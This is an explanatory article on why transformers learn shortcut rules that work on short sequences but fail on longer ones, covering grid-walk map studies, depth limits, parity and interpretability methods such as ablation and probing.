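# Shortcut rules in transformers that solve short sequences but fail on longer ones

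## Local rules, structured computation and sequence length

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, takes in a sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Many of its tasks, such as adding numbers or following directions, vary in length. A transformer trained on such a task sometimes learns a rule that works on short sequences but fails on longer ones because it uses only a small part of the input. Testing only on short sequences will not reveal this failure. Most of what researchers know about how these rules work inside a network comes from small models trained on artificial tasks, and may not apply to large language models.

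### One prompt, two routes to the answer

In a grid of named squares, the text "aa NORTH bb SOUTH" describes a walk that starts on aa, goes north to bb, and then goes south, so the next word should be aa. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on a million walks in this format. Each walk used new two-letter names so that the model could not memorise where a square lay.

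One route to the answer is copying. SOUTH undoes NORTH, so the walk must be back on the square before bb, and that name stands three words back in the prompt. The other route is a map. Put aa at coordinates (0, 0). NORTH adds (0, 1), which places bb at (0, 1), and SOUTH adds (0, −1), which brings the walk back to (0, 0), where aa is. In general the position after move $t$ is

$$p_t = p_{t-1} + d_t,$$

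where $d_t$ is the move, and the answer is whatever name the walk has already attached to $p_t$.

The two routes agree on this prompt but give different answers on a loop that Baumgartner and colleagues use as an example, "aa NORTH bb WEST cc SOUTH dd EAST". The map puts bb at (0, 1), cc at (−1, 1) and dd at (−1, 0), so EAST leads back to (0, 0) and the answer is aa. Copying the name three words back gives cc, which is wrong. A more careful version of the rule would copy only when the last direction reverses the one before it. EAST does not reverse SOUTH, so that version gives no answer here.

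Copying is a *local rule*, which bases its answer on a few tokens or one surface feature and ignores the rest of the structure the task defines. Keeping a map is *structured computation*, which tracks the quantities that define the task, such as position, and so can be correct where the local rule is wrong. An input on which the two give different answers, such as the four-move loop, is a *conflict input*.

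Each step of a path, a loop or a chain of inference is a *hop*. The first prompt is a two-hop loop and the second is a four-hop loop. Factual questions can also involve hops. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives the example "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Answering it takes two hops, first to Tesla's age at death, 86, and then to element 86, radon.

Updating a position as moves arrive is an instance of *state tracking*, which means keeping track of a system's current condition while reading a sequence of changes. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, describe a failure of state tracking in a large model. A user asked a fast version of Google's Gemini 3 to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to reply "higher" or "lower" to guesses. It replied "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70. No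 number fits all three replies. The state in this game is only a range of possible numbers, which was 1 to 40 after the second guess. This is a single anecdote, and Mozer and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained other models not to make this mistake.

*Length generalisation* is correct performance on sequences longer than those seen in training. For example, a map that works for four hops should also work for forty. Whether a trained transformer can generalise this way depends partly on its architecture.

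### Tokens, layers and heads

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the grid prompts, it is simplest to treat each name and each direction as one token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how the network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector at each position rather than replacing it, and the running total is usually called the *residual stream*. The model that Baumgartner and colleagues trained has twelve layers. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

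A layer has two parts. One part, the feedforward block, transforms the vector at each position separately. The other consists of *attention heads*, and these are the only components that move information between positions. A head at position $i$ gives every position $j$ up to and including its own a weight $a_{ij}$. The weights sum to one. The head then adds to the vector at $i$ the mixture

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W,$$

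where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and $W$ is a learned matrix that determines what the head reads from $x_j$ and how it writes the result. At the top of the stack the network converts the vector at the last position into *logits*, one score for each token in its vocabulary. A final step turns the scores into probabilities. When the grid model answers "aa", the logit for aa is the highest.

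Elhage and colleagues work out what very shallow transformers can do. With no layers, a model has access only to the current token, so the best it can do is learn which token tends to follow which ("Obama" after "Barack"). After SOUTH, such a model could only guess. One layer of attention adds patterns in which the current token and one earlier token together raise the score of some next token. This is enough for a single head to solve every two-hop loop by putting all its weight three tokens back and copying the name there. The map takes more computation, because the model must first add up the moves and then match the total against the totals for squares already visited.

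### Why depth limits dependent steps

A transformer uses each layer once in the pass that produces a token. Each layer processes all positions at the same time and can use only the output of lower layers, so a step that needs the result of another has to happen in a higher layer. Mozer and colleagues write the general update as $s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$, where the new state $s_t$ depends on the old state $s_{t-1}$ and the new input $x_t$. A transformer that carries out these updates one by one moves the state up at least one layer with each input, so a twelve-layer network can make at most twelve dependent updates this way.

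The limit matters even in short texts. Mozer and colleagues describe experiments by Lepori and colleagues on Gemma2-9B, a mid-sized Google model, that used the word "bank" in a story about a fishing trip. In the lower layers, the vector for "bank" mixed the meanings "riverbank" and "money bank", and it settled on "riverbank" only in deeper layers. Lower layers at later tokens had no access to that result, and the model made errors when its answer depended on it.

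Some problems need fewer layers than steps. Moves on an open grid can be added together, so a network can combine moves 1 and 2 while it combines moves 3 and 4, and then combine the pairs. Sixteen moves take four rounds. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the length is enough to recognise regular languages, the string patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can check. No fixed number of layers is enough for every length, unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. In the paper's construction, 32 layers are enough for strings of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers are enough for about 440,000. The proof does not guarantee that training will produce suitable weights, but Merrill and Sabharwal also trained models, and the depth needed for success closely followed the theory.

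Chains of facts seem harder to shortcut. To name the element whose atomic number equals Tesla's age at death, a network must first find that age, 86, and then look up element 86, unless it has stored the combined fact. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small models from scratch to answer questions of two, three and four hops in one pass. As the number of hops increased, the number of layers required grew linearly and the amount of training data required grew exponentially.

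A model can also get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps, known as chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes input to the next pass, so the first layer can use a result computed by the last. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) likens each written token to a recurrent state, and reports that a chain growing with the logarithm of the input length adds little power, while one growing in proportion to the length adds more. Claims about what a transformer can do in one pass therefore don't necessarily apply when the same model writes out its reasoning.

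### Two meanings of "shortcut"

Researchers use the word "shortcut" in two senses. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use it for a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under harder or more realistic conditions, because it relies on a misleading regularity in the data. Local rules are shortcuts in this sense. An image classifier that has learned to detect grass, for example, will do well on photographs of cows on grass but fail on a photograph of a cow on a beach. Another network diagnosed pneumonia from chest scans partly by recognising which hospital a scan came from, in some cases from a metal token in the image, and did much worse on scans from new hospitals.

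*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) uses "shortcut" to mean a network that reproduces a step-by-step process exactly, on every input of length $T$, with far fewer than $T$ layers (formally, the depth grows more slowly than $T$). Combining moves in pairs is a shortcut of this kind. The term *computational shortcut* distinguishes it from the misleading kind.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a partly learned computational shortcut can also be a shortcut in Geirhos's sense. In the parity task, a network must say whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. A shallow network can count all the 1s at once and then convert the count to odd or even, which is exact if the conversion is right for every possible count. But training covers only some counts, and Liu and colleagues found that accuracy dropped on strings whose counts had been rare in training.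 Such a network uses every token, unlike the copying rule, which ignores most of the input. It still fails on longer strings because they have larger counts.

### The inference problem

A local rule and a structured computation would both produce high accuracy on short inputs, so that accuracy does not show which one a model has learned. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this problem with a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules fit such data: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No test on similar pictures can separate these rules. When Geirhos and colleagues changed the locations, the network fell to random guessing, so it had learned to go by location. A test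 set of two-hop loops has the same defect, because a model that only copies would answer every question correctly.

Making the inputs longer does not fix this by itself; the long inputs also have to be conflict inputs. A model can finish a fifty-move walk that ends with NORTH and then SOUTH by copying, as easily as it could finish the two-hop loop.

Models can also take shortcuts on two-hop factual questions, which require combining two facts. If a question's starting point and answer often appeared together in the training text, a model may produce the answer without the intermediate step. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* describes a test set that excludes questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. On the remaining questions, the best models scored 80% at combining facts internally when the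 intermediate answer was a country but only 5% when it was a year, a gap that a single average over all two-hop questions would have hidden.

Failure on long inputs is also hard to interpret. The model may have been copying all along, it may have learned an exact method only for the counts in its training data, or it may have too few layers for longer inputs. Unfamiliar positions may also contribute, since transformers usually receive a signal that marks each token's position, and a long input contains positions that never appeared in training. Liu and colleagues tested this by randomly shifting positions during training so that the model was exposed to every position used in the test. Performance on longer strings improved but remained imperfect, so unfamiliar positions explained only part of the failure. Even a sound method becomes less accurate on longer inputs if it is slightly unreliable,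 because a procedure that gets each step right 99% of the time gets fifty steps in a row right only about 60% of the time.

In Redwood Research's tests of large models, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly when it had to answer at once, with no written reasoning. If each hop had the same independent chance of success, 60% on two hops would imply about 46% on three. The actual figure may be lower because the model has too few layers, because fewer of the longer questions can be answered by lucky association, or only because those questions involve harder facts. Accuracy figures alone can't show which explanation is right.

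Researchers therefore also look inside the network, mostly with three techniques. *Ablation* replaces part of the network's internal activity with zeros, an average over many inputs, or activity from another input, to see whether behaviour depends on that part.

*Activation patching* replaces activations in one run with activations from a run on a different input, to see what information they carry and whether the network uses it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which the experimenter saves activations from "The Louvre is in", inserts them while the model processes "The Colosseum is in", and checks whether the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris.

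A *probe* is a small model trained to read a quantity, such as a square's coordinates, from the network's internal activity. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but Ferrando and colleagues stress that it is not evidence that the network uses the information to make its prediction.

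## The two-step loop and the rule of reversing the last move

Baumgartner and colleagues used ablation, patching and a probe on their grid model, and measured its accuracy at many walk lengths. They concluded that it completes a two-hop loop by undoing the last move and completes longer loops from an internal map. The model also gets the longer loops right, so this is a case of two mechanisms in one network rather than a network that fails on longer walks. The evidence for the map is better than the evidence for the reversal rule.

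### One grid, three models

The network is GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters and twelve attention heads in each layer. Baumgartner and colleagues trained it on a million 120-step walks on a 4×4 grid. They chose that length because it is the expected time for a random walk to visit all 16 squares. They call the trained model the Foraging Model because its walks have no goal.

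They trained two more models to plan. Each receives a walk as context, then a start square and a goal square, and has to write the shortest path between the two squares. The first model's context was always a Hamiltonian path, a walk that visits every square exactly once. The second model began as a copy of the first and was then trained further on random walks of 10 to 50 steps. The training signal for both came only from the path the model wrote, not from predicting the context.

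The foraging model predicts the next step correctly 98.3% of the time on 5×5 grids, which are larger than any it trained on. It also completes Hamiltonian cycles, returning to the start after visiting every square, with 100% accuracy. A rule that copies the name before the current one would fail that task every time, because the walk left the start square many moves earlier.

### Reversal bias as the walk grows

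After a square's name, the model has to pick a direction. Baumgartner and colleagues measured how strongly it leans towards going back the way it came. If the last move was $d$ and its opposite is $d_{\text{rev}}$, the reverse bias is

$$B = z(d_{\text{rev}}) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|-1}\sum_{d' \in \mathcal{D},\; d' \neq d_{\text{rev}}} z(d'),$$

where $z(d)$ is the logit for direction $d$ and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of legal moves from the current square. The formula takes the score for going back and subtracts the average score of the other legal moves. They computed it on 500 random walks at every context length from 2 to 120 squares.

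This is a *length sweep*, which measures performance at many sequence lengths while keeping other factors as constant as possible. With two or three steps of context, the model's accuracy was 100% and its reverse bias was 0.114. At around 11 steps, accuracy fell to 71% and the bias to 0.029. Beyond 30 steps, accuracy was above 96% and the bias was close to zero. Baumgartner and colleagues interpret the dip in accuracy as the model's switch from a simple heuristic to reasoning from a map.

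The paper's main text and an appendix describe the bias in opposite directions, however. In the main text, a high value means that the model favours reversing its last move. The appendix gives "don't go backwards" as an example of the heuristic behind the same high values. The formula supports the main text, since a model that avoided going back would have a negative $B$. Someone who read only the appendix would learn the opposite rule because of this slip. The paper appeared at CogInterp, a NeurIPS workshop whose *Call for Papers* tells authors that reviewers need not consider appendices.

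The bias is also small. A difference of 0.114 logits makes reversal about 12% more likely than another typical legal move, because $e^{0.114} \approx 1.12$. On a square with four legal moves, the model would go back about 27% of the time instead of 25%. Even this small lead can decide the move, though, if the model always takes its highest-scoring direction.

A predictor with no reversal rule would show a larger reverse bias than Baumgartner and colleagues measured. Going back is always legal, because the walk has just come from there, while any other move might run off the edge. Suppose a walk starts on a random square, chooses evenly among its legal moves, and first moves north. Across the possible starting squares, the chances for the next move are about 34% south, 21% north, and 23% each for east and west. In logits, south leads the others by 0.40 to 0.46. The best possible predictor,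 using the size of the grid and no local rules, would therefore have a reverse bias of about 0.4 after one move, more than three times the measured value. Its bias would shrink as the walk revealed where the edges were, and would vanish once the predictor could determine its position, because every legal move is then equally likely.

The reverse bias should therefore fall as a model learns more about the grid, even if the model never switches from one strategy to another.

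Reversing the last move is also as accurate as any other way of picking a legal move when the aim is to guess the next move of a long random walk. The 16 squares have 48 exits in total, with two from each corner, three from each of the other edge squares and four from each central square. A long random walk is on a square with $k$ exits $k/48$ of the time, and its next move is a reversal with probability $1/k$. Each square therefore contributes $1/48$, and reversal matches the actual next move $16/48$, or one third, of the time. The same sum applies to any other rule that picks one legal move, so a perfect map would not help a model beat one third.

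### What the 71% might count

Because of that ceiling, accuracy above 96% is impossible if the model has to guess the walk's actual next direction, so it is unclear what Baumgartner and colleagues counted as correct. Their paper does not state the scoring rule for the sweep, so a reader would have to look for it in the linked code. The published numbers do rule out some possible rules.

| Possible scoring rule | What the rule implies | Fits 100%, then 71%, then 96%? |
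|---|---|---|
| The direction matches the walk's actual next move | No model can average more than about 33% on long walks | No |
| The direction is legal | Guessing blindly scores about 79% on long walks | Only if the model did worse than blind guessing near 11 steps |
| The square's name is right, given the actual next direction | After one move, about two thirds of next squares are new and their names are unguessable | No |
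| The same, but counting only squares already visited | After one or two moves, the only possible revisit is a reversal | Yes |
| The model picks a legal direction and also names the square correctly | After one or two moves, only a reversal can score | Yes |

A random choice among the four directions would be legal 79% of the time, by the same kind of sum as before. A long walk is on any given square with $k$ exits $k/48$ of the time, and a random direction is legal there with probability $k/4$, which adds up to $152/192$ over all the squares. A model that had learned only to reverse the last move would score 100%. An accuracy of 71% is lower than both, so it is hard to explain as a count of legal directions.

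The dip means something different under each of the last two rules in the table. If the sweep counted only revisited squares, the model often failed to name a square it had already seen when walks were near 11 steps. That would be a real weakness at intermediate lengths and would support the idea that the model switches from one strategy to another. *MapFormer* (2025) uses this rule on a similar grid task, computing accuracy only on revisited locations because a model can't predict a location's name with certainty on the first visit.

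If the model instead had to pick its own direction and then name the square, much of the dip could come from names that no model could know. With very little context, it reverses and names the square it has just left. By 11 steps, it reverses less often and much of the grid is still unexplored, so it sometimes moves onto a new square and has to invent a name. Later, few squares are new. Accuracy would therefore fall and recover even if the model used one map-based method throughout. To score above 96% as early as 30 steps, though, it would also have to favour squares it had already visited, since some squares are usually still unvisited then.

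A separate result makes this second rule more likely. Baumgartner and colleagues report that the model names the next square with 100% accuracy when it is given the direction, and with 98.3% accuracy when it must predict both the direction and the name. The 98.3% must count any legal pair as correct, because the model could not match the walk's own choices that often. They may have used the same rule in the sweep, but they do not say so. Until someone checks, the 71% is weak evidence that the model changes strategy.

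### Erasing past directions, layer by layer

Ablation provides the stronger evidence for a special short-range mechanism. The prompt now supplies the direction, as in "aa NORTH bb SOUTH", and the model only has to name the square where the loop closes.

Baumgartner and colleagues set the vectors of all earlier direction tokens to zero at the input to one layer, leaving the names and the final direction unchanged. In "aa NORTH bb SOUTH", only the vector at NORTH becomes zero. From that layer upwards, attention heads that attend to NORTH get no information from it. The model can still answer if lower layers have already copied the necessary information from NORTH into the vectors at bb or SOUTH, but otherwise that information is lost. Repeating the experiment at each layer shows by what depth the model no longer uses the earlier direction tokens. The results are averaged over 1,000 trials.

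On two-hop loops, accuracy was 65% with erasure at Layer 1 and 100% with erasure at Layer 2. On loops of 4 to 12 hops, accuracy was near zero with erasure in the early layers and 100% with erasure at Layer 8 or later. The text describes a sharp jump at Layer 8, but the graph's caption describes a recovery across Layers 6 to 8.

The attention patterns suggest how the early recovery happens. In Layer 1, several heads at the direction token attend mainly to the square before the current one. In "aa NORTH bb SOUTH", that square is aa, which is the correct answer. Baumgartner and colleagues describe this as a direct implementation of "reverse last move" and connect it to the reverse bias in the length sweep.

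The attention pattern appears too late to explain the reverse bias. The model chooses a direction at the token for the current square, and the pattern appears one token later, at the direction itself. Information in a transformer only flows forwards through the text, so activity at SOUTH cannot have influenced the model's earlier preference for SOUTH. The same heads might also do something useful at the name tokens, but the reported pattern does not show it. The sweep therefore concerns going back, while the ablation concerns recognising where going back leads.

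The attention pattern also fits copying better than reversal. To put weight on the name three tokens back, a head needs only that name's position. Checking that SOUTH undoes NORTH requires comparing the two directions. Baumgartner and colleagues illustrate the pattern with a four-hop loop, where the penultimate square is the wrong answer. Later layers must be able to override whatever those heads pass on or use it for something else. Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that on longer paths it may feed into deeper computation.

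### One candidate and one lost token

The two-hop loop is easier than the longer loops regardless of which rule the model uses, because it leaves fewer squares to guess from. The prompt "aa NORTH bb SOUTH" contains two names. Each step moves to a different square, so the answer cannot be bb, which leaves only aa. A model that did not track direction at all could still get every two-hop loop right by naming an earlier square. The same guess has three candidates in a four-hop loop and eleven in a twelve-hop loop, so it succeeds a third of the time and about 9% of the time, respectively.

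Baumgartner and colleagues refer to a Layer 12 in a twelve-layer network, which suggests that their Layer 1 is the first layer. If so, an erasure at its input removes NORTH before any part of the network has processed it. This leaves aa, a blank, bb and SOUTH, with nothing to indicate that SOUTH is a reversal. The model still answers aa in 65% of trials. It cannot have compared directions, so those answers must come from some tendency to name the earlier square. At Layer 2, one layer has already run, and the vector at bb or SOUTH may contain information about NORTH. The 100% at that layer is therefore compatible with either a real check for reversal or copying.

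The erasure also removes more tokens from longer prompts. A two-hop prompt loses one direction token, a four-hop prompt loses three, and a twelve-hop prompt loses eleven. The network was not trained on zeros, so eleven of them might badly disrupt its computation. Poor accuracy after early erasures would then reflect that disruption as well as the missing information.

If the number of zeros were the main cause, loops with more zeros should recover later, but Baumgartner and colleagues describe one common transition for all lengths from four hops to twelve. Near-zero accuracy on four-hop loops is also well below the 33% that guessing among earlier names would give. Something pushes the damaged model away from the right answer, and a habit of naming the second-to-last square would do that. In "aa NORTH bb WEST cc SOUTH dd EAST" it would produce cc. But badly disturbed activity might produce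 any name, and the paper reports only how often the model was right. Counting how many wrong answers were cc would help distinguish these two explanations.

A better control would use long walks that end in a reversal, such as a twelve-move walk whose last two moves are NORTH and SOUTH, with all the earlier directions erased. Such a prompt has many candidate names and many zeros, but undoing the last move still gives the right answer. If accuracy also recovered by Layer 2 on these walks, the early circuit would be specialized for reversals. If it recovered only at Layer 8, the early recovery on two-hop loops would be due more to the short prompt. The paper does not report this test.

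It also leaves out a simpler conflict input, the prompt "aa NORTH bb WEST", on which the two versions of the short-range rule disagree. Copying the second-to-last name gives aa, but a rule that first checks for reversal gives no answer, since WEST does not undo NORTH. The walk ends at (−1, 1), a square it has not visited before. The square's name is a new pair of letters, so there is no correct answer to predict. An experimenter could still test for copying by measuring the probability that the model gives to aa. A copying model would give aa a high probability, while a model that checks for reversal or keeps a map would give it almost none and spread its probability over unused names.

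The intact model very probably passes this test. After one move, a random walk turns back only about a third of the time, so a model that always copied would have been wrong on the other two thirds of such prompts in its training data, and training penalises an error that common. A more revealing version would erase NORTH at Layer 1 and compare the endings WEST and SOUTH. Without NORTH, the network has no evidence that separates the two cases. If it answered aa about 65% of the time after WEST too, its early success on two-hop loops would be due only to copying.

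Undoing a move always leads back to the previous square, so a rule that checks for reversal never contradicts a map. Even a perfect result on the intact model would therefore not distinguish the two, and evidence for a distinct reversal mechanism has to come from inside the network.

### The evidence for a map

The deeper computation has more support, from several pieces of evidence. One is that loops of four or more hops are conflict inputs for copying, yet the model still answered them with 100% accuracy when the erasure came at Layer 8 or later. The information in the direction tokens must have moved elsewhere by then. The ablation alone does not show where, because it spares the names and the final direction token, which could have gathered information from the whole prompt over the previous seven layers. The model might have stored a map at the names, or it might already have worked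 out the answer at the last token.

A probe helps with that question. Baumgartner and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to predict a square's coordinates from the vector at its name:

$$\hat{y} = W h + b,$$

where $h$ is the vector and $\hat{y}$ is the pair of estimated coordinates. The score, $R^2$, is the share of the variation in the true coordinates that the probe accounts for. It rose from 0.15 at Layer 1 to about 0.93 at Layer 8. Names are fresh in every walk, so the probe could not have succeeded by learning where a particular name usually sits. The coordinates are present at the names by the same depth at which the model stops needing the direction tokens. That coincidence is the best argument for the map, although a probe cannot show that the network uses what the probe reads.

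Baumgartner and colleagues also call the coordinate system "genuinely Cartesian", because the directions in the network's activity that stand for $x$ and $y$ are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.0415. This adds little, because unrelated directions would also be almost perpendicular. GPT-2 small uses vectors of 768 numbers, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.036 in absolute value.

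Another experiment used activation patching to find out what Layer 1 contributes. The experimenters took the vector at a direction token in one prompt and inserted it at the direction token of another prompt with a different current square and direction. In 97.4% of trials, the model then named the square that lay in the inserted direction from its own current square. In 2.2% it gave the answer to the other prompt, and in 0.4% it gave something else. The number of trials is 100 in the paper's text and 1,000 in a caption, but only 1,000 can be right, since 97.4% of 100 is not a whole number.

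If Layer 1 had already written the name of the next square into that vector, the patch would have moved the name too, and the 2.2% would have been much larger. The vector mostly carries an instruction such as "go east", which later layers apply to whatever square the walk has reached. How surprising this is depends on what the patch moved, which the paper describes in two ways. According to the caption, it moved only the output of Layer 1's attention heads, but according to the text, it moved the whole vector that comes out of the layer. The whole vector still contains the original token, because each layer adds to what is there, so moving it would be close to swapping the word SOUTH for EAST and would nearly guarantee a 97.4% success rate.

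Many heads help transfer the direction. When Baumgartner and colleagues kept only one Layer 1 head at a time and set the others to zero, six of the twelve heads could each transfer the direction in at least 60% of trials. They call the stages between Layer 1 and the finished coordinates "largely a black box".

Adding up moves shouldn't take eight layers, so the foraging model's depth is puzzling. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes transformers with one or two layers, trained on random walks that must end at a set point. A probe could read the walker's position right after the first attention block. Those walks contain only moves and no place names. The foraging model also has to match its position to names scattered through the prompt, and it may use the other layers for that.

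The closest parallel comes from *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026), which studied a much larger network, with 48 layers, trained on random taxi rides through Manhattan. Erasing the network's record of past positions made the taxi's current intersection harder to read from its activity, but erasing the past moves did not. The network keeps updating an estimate of the taxi's position, so it doesn't need to go back over the full list of turns.

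Beckmann and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the position it encodes, a test that the foraging model lacks. They edited the activity that encodes the taxi's position to place the taxi at an intersection next to the destination, then checked whether the next predicted move went there. This worked in at least one scene for 99.3% of the intersections they could test, which shows that the network does use the encoded position. An equivalent experiment on the foraging model would shift a square's coordinates along the probe's directions and check whether the model named a different square. The comparison is limited because the Manhattan network learned a single fixed map during training, while the foraging model has to build a new one from each prompt.

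Both networks represent places similarly if they allow the same moves, whether those places are squares in the foraging model or intersections in the Manhattan network. In Layers 11 and 12 of the foraging model, the central squares merge into one cluster and the four corners form four separate ones. Predicting the next direction depends on which moves are legal, so two places that allow the same moves can share an answer even if they are far apart.

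Large language models may not build maps like this. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave short relational puzzles, such as family trees and age orderings, to eleven open models with up to about 70 billion parameters. The models mostly stored relations as separate links between pairs and combined them when a question required it, rather than placing everything in one coordinate system. The puzzles were much shorter than a 120-step walk and the models had no special training on them, so these findings do not contradict the foraging model's results. However, they make it risky to assume that the foraging model's mechanism also exists in commercial chatbots.

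### The models trained on shortest paths

In the two planning models, by contrast, accuracy recovered gradually with depth, without a sudden jump, when Baumgartner and colleagues erased the direction tokens in the context walk. They infer that these models keep working out positions from the list of moves through all twelve layers and never reach a point where a finished map can replace the list.

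Baumgartner and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, saying that wandering produces a map and goal-directed paths produce something more brittle. But the models' tasks also differed. The foraging model learned to predict every token of its walks, including the names, and in the ablation it had to produce only a single name. The planning models learned only from the paths they wrote, and in the ablation they had to produce a complete shortest path. Performance on a task that needs several correct steps could recover more gradually for that reason alone. Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that they have not explained how the planning models fail.

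One of those failures is the study's clearest example of accuracy collapsing when context length changes. The model trained on Hamiltonian paths scored 100% when its context had the usual 16 squares and 0% at every other length. The model may have relied on each part of the prompt appearing at a fixed position, which worked as long as every context had the same length. Reversal cannot be the cause, because a path that visits every square once never turns back.

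Further training on walks of 10 to 50 steps raised accuracy above 97% across that range. Accuracy improved only partly on larger grids, averaging 42.2% on 5×5 grids and 17.38% on 6×6 grids. The retrained model did well on straight runs from one edge of a 5×5 grid to the other, scoring 78%, even though these need four moves in a row in one direction and the training grid has room for only three. The greatest distance between start and goal on a 4×4 grid is six moves, and the model scored 28.6% when they were farther apart than that. In the ablation, it depended on the direction tokens just as the original model had. Training on varied lengths removed the failure at unfamiliar context lengths but, as far as the ablation can detect, did not change the underlying computation.

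## Counting instead of stepping in parity and other finite-state tasks

A network can use every token of its input, give exact answers at the lengths it trained on, and still fail on longer sequences. The clearest cases come from finite-state processes, in which a system has a fixed set of possible states and each new symbol moves it from one state to another:

$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t).$$

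Here $q_t$ is the state after $t$ symbols, $\sigma_t$ is the latest symbol, and $\delta$ is a table that gives the next state for every pair of old state and symbol. For example, a lamp with one push-button has two states, on and off. The symbol 1 means a push, which toggles the lamp, and 0 means no push. If the lamp starts off, it ends up on exactly when the number of 1s is odd, so tracking its state is the parity task.

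### Combining transitions

Applying $\delta$ once per symbol would take at least one layer each time, or 100 layers for 100 symbols.

The alternative is to combine symbols in pairs, as with the moves on the open grid, but without adding them. The network works out what each block of symbols does before knowing the state at its start. The block 1 0 1 leaves the lamp as it was, and the block 1 0 0 switches it. Each block has a small table that lists an end state for every possible starting state, and the tables of two neighbouring blocks combine into one. Repeating this reduces a string of 100 symbols to a single table in seven rounds.

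Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can do this for every finite-state process, with a depth that grows as the logarithm of the sequence length. The tables take up little room, since the vectors grow in proportion to the number of states, $|Q|$, and the feedforward blocks in proportion to $|Q|^2$.

Many processes need even fewer layers. For example, a robot on a circular track with eight positions might have two instructions, "advance" and "turn round". Counting how often each instruction appears isn't enough to find the robot's final position, because the order matters. "Advance, turn round, advance" brings the robot back to its start, while "advance, advance, turn round" leaves it two positions away. But a network can first count the turns before each "advance", since an even number means the robot is facing its original direction. It can then add 1 for each forward advance, subtract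 1 for each backward one, and take the remainder after dividing by eight. This takes the same number of stages for ten instructions as for ten thousand.

The second theorem extends this to all *solvable* processes. It uses a 1965 result in algebra by Krohn and Rhodes, which breaks such a process into counters that wrap around, like the robot's position, and memory cells that a new value can overwrite. The number of layers depends on the number of states but not on sequence length. The theorem has limited practical use because its bound on width grows exponentially with the number of states, and the algebraic result shows that a breakdown exists without giving a way to find it.

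A transformer with two layers can track a walk on a line with a wall at each end, however long the line or the walk, if it has an extra operation called max-pooling. Without max-pooling, it has to be wider or somewhat deeper. Adding up all the moves can give the wrong position because a move into a wall has no effect. On four squares numbered 0 to 3, a walk that starts on 0 and goes right, right, right, right, left ends on 2, but the moves sum to 3. The network can instead find the walk's latest contact with a wall and add up only the moves after it. It can find some of these contacts without following the walk, because three moves right in a row lead to square 3 from any square. The grid walks of the foraging model never run into an edge, so a plain sum gives the exact position.

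The fourth theorem covers processes that are not solvable, the smallest of which comes from the 60 "even" reorderings of five objects. No transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width can follow such a process at every length unless two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are the same. Both classes describe what logic circuits of manageable size can compute. A TC⁰ circuit has a fixed number of layers, but each gate can read any number of inputs, and some gates take a majority vote. An NC¹ circuit's depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length, but each gate reads only a few inputs. NC¹ includes everything in TC⁰, and theorists conjecture, but have not proved, that it includes more. A fixed-depth transformer can compute only what TC⁰ circuits can, while following reorderings of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹.

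None of these theorems guarantees that training will find suitable weights. The limit applies only to sufficiently long sequences, so it doesn't rule out a shallow network that handles reorderings at length 100.

### Parity by counting

A transformer needs only one layer to compute parity. For the string 1 0 1 1 0, an attention head that weights all five positions equally outputs the average of the bits, 3/5. Multiplying this by the length gives the number of 1s, 3, which the feedforward block then has to convert into "odd". In Mozer and colleagues' terms, a single function of the whole sequence has replaced a nested series of updates.

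The count is correct at any length if the network represents numbers precisely enough. Converting the count to odd or even is harder to extend to longer strings, because the answer flips each time the count goes up by one, which makes a zigzag on a graph. Each ordinary artificial neuron can add only about one bend to this curve, so the feedforward block in Liu and colleagues' construction has to grow with the length of the string. Neurons with a repeating response, such as a sine wave, would avoid this, but standard transformers don't have them. In practice, a trained network memorises the zigzag for the counts that appeared in training.

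Random bit strings cover few of the possible counts of 1s. At length 100, the number of 1s averages 50 with a standard deviation of 5, so about 95% of strings contain between 40 and 60. Only about three strings in ten million contain 75 or more, and the networks in the experiments below were trained on at most a million. At length 150, about half of strings contain at least 75 ones. At length 200, the average is 100 and the standard deviation about 7, so more than 99.9% of strings have counts that almost never appeared in training.

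Training does not teach the feedforward block to keep alternating its answer for counts outside the training range. If the curve stops bending there, the network gives the same answer for every larger count and is right about half the time. The method then works only up to a certain length, although its first stage still counts correctly.

A network that computes parity with high accuracy on long random strings must depend on practically all of its input, so it can't be following a local rule. When the bits are random, any rule that ignores even one of them is right only half the time.

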